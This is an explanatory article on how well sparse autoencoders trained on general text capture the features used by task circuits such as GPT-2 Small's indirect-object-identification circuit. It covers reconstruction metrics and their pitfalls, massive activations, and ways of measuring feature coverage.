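# How well sparse autoencoders trained on general text cover the features used by task-specific circuits

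## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is a task circuit?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, use SAEs because these directions are often easier to understand than the raw activations. Most people train SAEs on activations from broad web text, but they often want to explain something much narrower, such as how the model picks the right name to finish a sentence. An SAE that rebuilds activations well across web text may not contain the directions that this narrow behaviour uses.

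### What a transformer computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer carries a long vector of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for every position so far and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already in the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

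$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) "Activations" is the general word for the numbers at any of these points, whether in the stream, in a head's output or inside an MLP block. After the last layer the model converts the stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. Because every component works by addition, the final stream is a plain sum of contributions, and one can ask what each component put in.

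### More features than dimensions

Studying activations one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". On this view, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space that generally involves many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks and were cautious about how far it would generalise to real ones.

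A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so when superposition represents more than $n$ features, some directions overlap, and a measurement of one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that superposition can still work if each feature is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinear readout can suppress the remaining interference. Their smallest example represents two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance.

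Superposition is less well established in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there, partly because neurons that respond to several things can also appear in networks with enough neurons to represent each thing separately.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. An encoder takes an activation $a$ with $n$ numbers and computes $m$ new numbers $f$, where $m$ is much larger than $n$ and most entries of $f$ are zero. A decoder then turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat a$ of the original. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the standard version:

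$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\, d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices and the bias vectors $b$. Each of the $m$ units is called a latent. Latent $j$ has an activation strength $f_j$, which changes with the input, and a decoder direction $d_j$, which is fixed after training. The difference $a - \hat a$ is the error term, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

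No one labels anything during training. The SAE minimises a loss averaged over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\,\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 \Big]$$

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The second term adds up the latent strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Penalising the number of active latents (its average per token is called L0) would be more direct, but that count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. An SAE could also shrink the penalty without becoming sparser by making every $f_j$ tiny and every $d_j$ very long, so training usually fixes each decoder direction at length one.

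We say "latent" rather than "feature" because whether a latent matches any feature of the model still has to be established. The number of latents in an SAE also doesn't show how many features the model represents. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, but its makers chose that number as the width of the dictionary.

Later designs mostly change how the encoder selects the active latents. In the standard ReLU version, the penalty also weakens latents that should be strongly active, a side effect called shrinkage. A gated SAE uses separate paths to compute whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest encoder values for each activation, so the user sets the number of active latents directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above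 the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Two relatives of TopK are also common. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so the earliest latents have to cover general properties.

### Indirect object identification

A circuit is a small set of model parts that together cause a given behaviour. If we represent the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is a subgraph responsible for the behaviour. The nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or smaller units such as single neurons and SAE latents.

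Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out what became the standard example. They studied GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes of the prompt matter here:

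- the indirect object name (IO), which appears once and is the right answer, here "Mary";
- the subject name (S), which appears twice, here "John";
- the order of the two names in the opening clause (Pos), here with the indirect object first.

The place, the object and the sentence template vary too, but they do not determine the answer.

The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Plain accuracy is lower because a third token can have a higher logit than both names. Makelov and colleagues report about 91% on their own version of the prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 Small on IOI.

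Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other scores for this kind of work. Components that raise both names' logits equally, such as any that only predict "a name comes next", don't affect it. It also changes in proportion to even small contributions, whereas raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. However, an intervention that only damages the model can lower the wrong name's logit and so look like an improvement.

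### The heads in the circuit

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function.

| Class of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using the output of the Previous Token heads |
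| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and lower the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are disabled |

Put together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The S-Inhibition heads deserve a closer look, because they carry two separate signals about which name to avoid. One is the identity of the repeated name and the other is its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by feeding these heads activations from altered prompts, and found that the logit difference came close to

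$$2.31\,S_{\mathrm{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\mathrm{tok}}$$

$S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $S_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of name identity at this point in the circuit. An SAE that captured every name but not their order would miss most of what these four heads contribute.

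### Patching and ablation

The main tool for finding such heads is activation patching. It goes as follows.

1. Choose a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs in a single respect. For IOI one can change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved value.
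4. Measure how far the logit difference moves back towards its clean value.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result as

$$\frac{LD_{\mathrm{patched}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{LD_{\mathrm{clean}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

so that 1 means full recovery and 0 means no effect. One repeats the procedure for every component of interest.

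Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests sufficiency, meaning whether the patched part is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour suffers without that part. The two tests can disagree. If the model needs two heads at once, restoring either alone achieves nothing, while corrupting either breaks the behaviour. If each head can do the job alone, restoring either is enough, but corrupting only one changes little, so a necessity test makes both look useless. For example, when Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the Backup Name Movers took over.

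Ablation is related to patching but cruder. It removes a component's information without reference to a particular alternative prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which is less disruptive because later layers may depend on the output's typical value. The choice of prompts determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information that one name occurs twice.

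They then tested the circuit by mean-ablating every attention head outside it, and the remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two matched for most sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The analysis also left the MLP blocks untouched, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. The IOI circuit is therefore incomplete, though it is well understood by the standards of the field.

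The circuit found also depends on the search method. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: swapping names and adding random noise to the second subject name. When they scored effects by probability, swapping names flagged one of the three Name Movers and neither of two Duplicate Token heads. Adding noise flagged no Name Movers and one Duplicate Token head.

More recent work raises doubt about whether each task has its own circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five newer models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. Circuits of single neurons were far more specific to their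 task, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that models use different circuits for different templates of the same task. These results don't overturn the analysis of GPT-2 Small, which rests on much closer study of individual heads, but they mean that a score "on the IOI circuit" applies to particular heads and sentence templates, and could change with either.

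### Where the two can come apart

An SAE's loss is averaged over its training activations, so a dictionary trained on web text reaches a low loss by covering that text's variation in language, subject, style and format. IOI prompts hardly differ in any of these ways. Two of them can contain the same words, with "Mary and John" in one and "John and Mary" in the other, and the circuit depends on that difference. A dictionary that blurred the two prompts together might barely raise the average loss on web text, but it would lose the signal the S-Inhibition heads most depend on. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well on average and still leave the task's information in the error term, though experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

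Such experiments compare SAEs trained on activations from different kinds of text. A generic SAE is trained on activations from broad text, such as OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, or the Pile, a large mixed collection. Makelov and colleagues call these "full-distribution" SAEs. A task SAE uses only prompts from one task, such as thousands of IOI sentences. A domain SAE falls between the two and uses varied text from one field or use, such as medicine or chat.

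A task SAE has an advantage on its own task, but someone must know the task in advance and write prompts for it, and a dictionary fitted to sentences about Mary and John is unlikely to help with anything else. A generic SAE is appealing because researchers could train it once and then use it to study behaviours nobody had thought of beforehand, but this works only if its dictionary contains the relevant features.

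## How is reconstruction measured, and what can a good score hide?

Researchers usually describe an SAE's reconstruction with L0, explained variance and loss recovered. Each is an average over many tokens of text, so it is easy to compute and compare. But the average can be good even when reconstruction fails completely on a rare task such as IOI.

### Sparsity and explained variance

Written as a formula, L0 is

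$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{f_j(a) > 0\}\Big]$$

L0 is an average over the tokens of the evaluation text, so an SAE with an L0 of 50 may use 10 latents on one token and 200 on another. Reconstruction generally improves when an SAE uses more latents, so a reconstruction score means little without the SAE's L0.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction accounts for. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

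$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(a_i - \hat a_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(a_i)}$$

Each variance runs over tokens, and the sums run over the $n$ dimensions of the activation. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1. An SAE that outputs the mean activation on every token scores 0, and a worse one can score below 0.

Many papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) instead. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, define it as the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation $\bar a$:

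$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar a\rVert^2}$$

If the SAE's errors average to zero, FVU equals $1 - \mathrm{EV}$. Otherwise the two differ, because a constant error has no variance. An SAE that is off by the same vector on every token gets a perfect EV, but its FVU includes that error. This can matter on new text, where an SAE may reconstruct the differences between prompts well but shift every reconstruction by the same small vector.

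Both formulas sum squared distances, so a token with a very large activation counts more than an ordinary one. Likewise, a direction along which activations vary widely counts more than one along which they vary little, whether or not the model uses it more.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered is meant to check whether the rest of the model can still use the reconstruction. It takes three runs over the same text:

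1. Run the model normally and record its average cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Call this $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{clean}}$.
2. Run it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at the chosen layer, which gives $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}}$.
3. Run it a third time with zeros in place of that activation, which gives $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}}$.

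The score is then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

An SAE that always outputs zero scores 0% on this measure, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100% (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the measure, applying it to 1,000 held-out 128-token sequences from the Pile.

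The zero baseline can make a damaging reconstruction score well. Suppose the normal loss is 3, setting the activations to zero raises it to 13, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.5. The score is $(13 - 3.5)/(13 - 3) = 95\%$. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 3.5 means about 3%, which makes it a much worse language model. If a less damaging baseline, such as replacing the activations with their mean, raised the loss only to 6, the same SAE would score 83%.

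In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, yet with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. They point out that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

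A simple remedy is to report the raw increase in loss, $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{clean}}$, often called delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues use it as their main measure. But delta loss still can't be compared between different places in the model. In their results, SAEs on the residual stream had a consistently higher delta loss than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although FVU was roughly similar. They attribute this to the residual stream carrying everything later layers receive from earlier ones, whereas a single block's output is a small part of it.

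Delta loss is also an average over all next-token predictions. The IOI prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, and only the prediction after the last one needs the circuit. Suppose the model was sure of "Mary", but an SAE removed the information about which name to choose, so the model now gives each name a probability of one half. The loss on that prediction would rise by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Averaged over the prompt, the rise is about 0.05, and if such prompts made up 1% of the evaluation text, it would be 0.0005 overall, too small for anyone to notice.

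*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports this by comparing fully trained SAEs with SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. Full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better results in only 21 for detecting a concept from a single latent and only 20 for editing the model's behaviour.

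### How a task disappears from the average

A made-up example shows how much explained variance can miss. Suppose the activations on general text have a total variance of 100, and 1% of the tokens come from indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. On those tokens, the task's attributes (the two names, their roles and their order) contribute a variance of 20. An SAE that misses these attributes entirely but reconstructs everything else perfectly would lose 1% of 20, or 0.2, so it would still explain 99.8% of the total variance.

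On general text, its average squared error is $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$, so its explained variance is 99.8%. On the task prompts alone, the error is 20. If nothing else varies there, the total variance around the prompts' own mean is also 20, so the explained variance is 0%.

The law of total variance explains the gap. It splits the variance of a mixed population into the variance within each group and the variance between the groups' means. With a share $p$ of tokens from the task ($T$) and the rest from other text ($O$),

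$$V = \underbrace{p\,V_T + (1-p)\,V_O}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{p\,\lVert \mu_T - \mu\rVert^2 + (1-p)\,\lVert \mu_O - \mu\rVert^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

where $V_T$ and $V_O$ are the variances around each group's own mean ($\mu_T$ or $\mu_O$), and $\mu$ is the mean of all the tokens together. The differences between one IOI prompt and another enter only through $p\,V_T$, which is 0.2 here. However large $V_T$ is, a small enough $p$ makes it irrelevant to the total.

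The between-group part matters when someone evaluates an SAE on task prompts but keeps the mean from general text. IOI prompts resemble each other and differ from most web text, so their mean may lie far from the overall mean. If the squared distance between the two means is 80, the denominator on task prompts is $20 + 80 = 100$, and the same SAE scores 80%.

| Evaluation | Variance to explain | Squared error | Explained variance |
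|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 100 | 0.2 | 99.8% |
| Task prompts, around the general mean | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Task prompts, around their own mean | 20 | 20 | 0% |

The 80% comes entirely from properties that all the IOI prompts share. These properties don't help the circuit choose between "Mary" and "John".

Real prompts also vary in their places, objects and templates, so an SAE that missed the attributes would usually score somewhat above zero even when variance is measured around the task's own mean. If the order of the names contributed only 1 of the 20 units of variance, an SAE that captured everything except the order would still score 95%, even though the S-Inhibition heads depend most on the order. Measuring around the task's own mean is a large improvement, but variance is still only a rough guide to what the circuit uses.

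### Massive activations

A single direction with enormous variance can also distort the score. Transformers often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, frequently the first. They are connected to attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention largely regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effect on SAEs in ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction in which activations vary most.

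An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so its errors lie nearly all in the other directions. Delisle and Tan call the variance in those directions content variance. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$$

and because the first term is close to zero, the content error is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported error. For Qwen-2.5-7B this factor is roughly 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance and left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

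Their correction, PC1 bypass, keeps the dominant direction away from the SAE:

1. Subtract the mean from each activation and find PC1.
2. Remove the activation's component along PC1 and store it as a single number.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. Add the stored component and the mean back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model.

Results for five of the models are below. All the SAEs use up to 64 latents per token, and the bypass adds one number for PC1.

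| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance explained | Content variance explained, with bypass | Rise in loss, without → with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 74.5% | 75.7% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 78.2% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 79.2% | 79.4% | 0.089 → 0.084 |
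| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

Qwen's SAEs have the best usual score in the table and Gemma-2-9B's have the worst, but Qwen's rank last on content variance. Bypass helps Qwen a lot and the other models only a little, so its main benefit for them is a more accurate score. Part of the gain comes from freeing up latents. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs in three models that Delisle and Tan checked used about 63 of their 64 latents on directions partly aligned with PC1.

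The same problem affects which latents look important. Researchers often rank latents by how much the loss rises when they set each one to zero, and study the top of the list. But many different sets of latents can add up to PC1, with their other parts cancelling out. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation and raises the loss a lot. Each training run finds a different set, so in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a run with another random seed. Across the seven affected models, bypass raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

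With an existing SAE, one can leave the dictionary unchanged and drop the latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of the active latents and made the top 50 about as repeatable as bypass did. It also helped on some models when Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 latents to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". On Pythia-1.4B, these edits succeeded 0% of the time with the original ranking, 31.9% with the filtered ranking and 37.5% with bypass. The gains were below 10 points on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, Pythia-160M stayed at zero, and Gemma-2-2B was at 64% to 65% throughout. Anyone who builds a task circuit from top-ranked latents should probably check first whether any of them align with PC1.

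This problem is much smaller in many public SAEs. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the content error was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported error. Gemma Scope leaves out special tokens such as the marker that begins a text, and OpenAI's SAEs first rescale each activation to the same length. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, however, the typical ratio was 2.1. Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so 33% doesn't estimate what the best available SAE would leave out. Even with PC1 removed, a rare task can account for so little of the content variance that errors on it barely affect the score.

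### Early tests on other text and longer contexts

Researchers noticed early that an SAE's score may not hold on text unlike its training text. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, one of the first widely used public sets, has an SAE with about 25,000 latents for each of 12 points in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Each SAE trained on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, in passages of 128 tokens.

In 2024, researchers tested these SAEs on OpenWebText passages of 1,024 tokens. The results were reasonable up to position 128, but L0, reconstruction error and delta loss all rose steeply after that, especially in the early layers. Some later layers still gave reasonable results until about position 200. The text came from the same source as the training data, so the greater length was enough to make the SAEs fail.

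The researchers also used two reading tests. On 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-2 Small was right 26.6% of the time. Substituting SAE reconstructions barely reduced this in early layers but noticeably reduced it in late layers. The Children's Book Test has much longer prompts, with 20 sentences of context before the question, and here reconstructions in early layers did more harm. They cut GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 41.9% to about 0%, while reconstructions in later layers cut it to about two-thirds of its normal level. Because this test changed both the kind of text and its length, it can't show which caused the damage, though the OpenWebText result suggests it was mostly length.

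The most useful finding for task circuits is that on LAMBADA, the average rise in loss over a passage was about the same whether the model kept or lost its right answer. So even on the task's own text, the usual score didn't show whether the model could still do the task.

These are old SAEs, and training on longer passages should help with the length problem. Length still affects the scores of newer SAEs, sometimes without any real change in quality. Delisle and Tan evaluated a public SAE for Pythia-160M on Wikipedia text and found that it explained 97.6% of the variance with 128-token passages and 88.1% with 2,049-token passages. Outside the first principal component, it did slightly better on the long passages (82.2% against 80.6%). First tokens make up a smaller share of long passages, so the massive activations that inflate the score are rarer.

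### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Comparing a generic SAE with a task SAE requires evaluating both on the same tokens, with the same special tokens left out and the same mean in the denominator. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero and climbs quickly over the first few tokens, so a score on 14-token IOI prompts isn't comparable to one on their usual 1,024-token sequences. Their SAEs' delta loss also varied across parts of the Pile. It was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection. Because some texts are easier than others, a task SAE's high score on its task means little without the generic SAE's score on the same prompts.

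The generic and task SAEs should have the same L0 on the task prompts, not just on the training text. The number of active latents can change with the input, except in a TopK SAE, so a generic SAE that uses 60 latents on web text might use 30 on IOI prompts. Comparing it on those prompts with a task SAE that uses 60 would be unfair.

SAEs need to have the same width when their reconstruction errors are compared, because more latents make low error easier to reach. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE could have a separate latent for each possible activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, but would explain nothing.

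Training tokens are harder to match. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, with more for the wider ones, whereas *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained its medical SAEs on 49 million. Matching the total is the natural choice, but the generic SAE is then trained on far less task text. If 1% of its text were task prompts, it would need 100 million tokens to include as many of them as a task SAE gets in 1 million. A comparison at equal totals therefore measures the effect of choosing the text, and a generic SAE trained for longer might close some of the gap.

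Loss recovered is comparable between two SAEs only if both scores use the same baseline, computed on the same prompts. Zeroing a layer may raise the loss by 10 on web text and by a very different amount on IOI prompts, so the same percentage can correspond to different increases in loss from the SAE. Reporting the clean loss, the loss with the SAE and the loss with the activation deleted avoids this problem, because readers can then compute the score against whichever baseline they prefer.

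## How can one tell which features a sparse autoencoder has found?

A reconstruction score is one number for the whole activation, so it can't show which features an SAE has kept. To find out whether an SAE has a latent for "the indirect object comes first", someone has to label prompts with and without that property and search the dictionary for a latent that tells them apart. Feature coverage is the result of doing this for a whole list of features:

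$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\, s(j,c) \ge \tau\Big\}$$

Here $L$ is the list, $s(j,c)$ measures how well latent $j$ matches feature $c$, and $\tau$ is the lowest score that counts as a match.

Measured coverage depends largely on how the list of features to look for is drawn up. Suppose a set of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts uses 50 names in two roles, and an SAE has a latent for every name in each role but none for the order of the names. If the list has a separate entry for each name in each role, plus one for the order, coverage is 100 out of 101. If the list has one entry for each attribute that matters to the circuit (the name in each role and the order), coverage is 2 out of 3.

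Labels can also be wrong, or finer than what the SAE has learned. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE latents for two image models to human labels on photographs. Of the four bird photographs that most strongly activated the latents matched to "orange upperparts", three didn't have that label and showed birds that were orange underneath. The SAE had apparently learned "orange", which wasn't a label on its own.

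### London boroughs and rare concepts

An early large test of coverage came from the AI company Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To look for a concept, the researchers took these steps:

1. Give the model a short prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
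2. Take the five latents that are most active on the last token.
3. Have a language model describe what each latent responds to.
4. Have a person judge whether any description singles out the concept, or part of it.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

They then checked 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how often each word occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was slightly below

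$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

for all three SAEs. A live latent is one that still activates on some text. About 65% of the largest SAE's latents were dead, which left roughly 12 million, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

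This suggests that changing the training text could work as well as enlarging the dictionary, because a feature that is rare on the web can be common in a set of task prompts. But Templeton and colleagues didn't test this. They trained their SAEs on nearly the same mix of text as Claude, so they couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be frequent in the SAE's training data or in the model's. A concept without its own latent may also be represented by a combination of latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

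SAEs trained on narrow data can still miss rare concepts. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on a collection of bird photographs and tested them against that collection's labels. Very few of the birds have "purple underparts", and none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the latents matched to this attribute showed it. They attribute this to the lack of examples, but this SAE also had only 256 latents for 312 attributes.

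### Precision, recall and F1

With labelled examples, one can replace the human judge with a count. Take 1,000 IOI prompts, of which 100 have "Mary" as the indirect object, and a latent that is active on 80 of those 100 and on 40 of the others. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the labelled examples that it catches:

$$P = \frac{80}{80+40} = 0.67, \qquad R = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.73$$

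F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is usually easier to estimate for an SAE trained on web text, because one can read the passages on which a latent is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble estimating recall, which requires an unbiased collection of text about the concept.

F1 depends on how common the feature is among the examples. A latent that is active on every prompt can't distinguish between prompts, but it has an F1 of 0.18 for "Mary", which appears in 10% of them, and 0.67 for a given order of the names, which appears in half. The same F1 threshold is therefore much easier to meet for common features than for rare ones.

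A test on GPT-2 Small shows how one of these scores can be misleading when used alone. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs, and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". For each sentence, they recorded the latent most active on the word. An ideal SAE would have the same top latent when the meanings match and different ones when they don't.

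They also computed specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings that also have different top latents. An SAE with random activations reached the maximum because its top latent almost never repeats. Among trained SAEs, specificity rose in the deeper layers of GPT-2 Small even as reconstruction got worse. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers separate word meanings better, but less consistent top latents would also raise specificity.

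ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 scores, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The TopK SAEs used 96 to 384 active latents, far more than usual, so the ranking may not hold for sparser SAEs. The most active latent may also be unrelated to the word's meaning.

### AUROC and the choice of threshold

The counts above treat a latent as either on or off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also uses the strength of the activation. It is the probability that the latent is more active on a random example with the feature than on a random example without it, with ties counting as half:

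$$A = \Pr(f^+ > f^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(f^+ = f^-)$$

A useless latent scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Some researchers "fold" the score by taking the larger of $A$ and $1-A$, which also counts a latent as a detector if it turns off whenever the feature is present.

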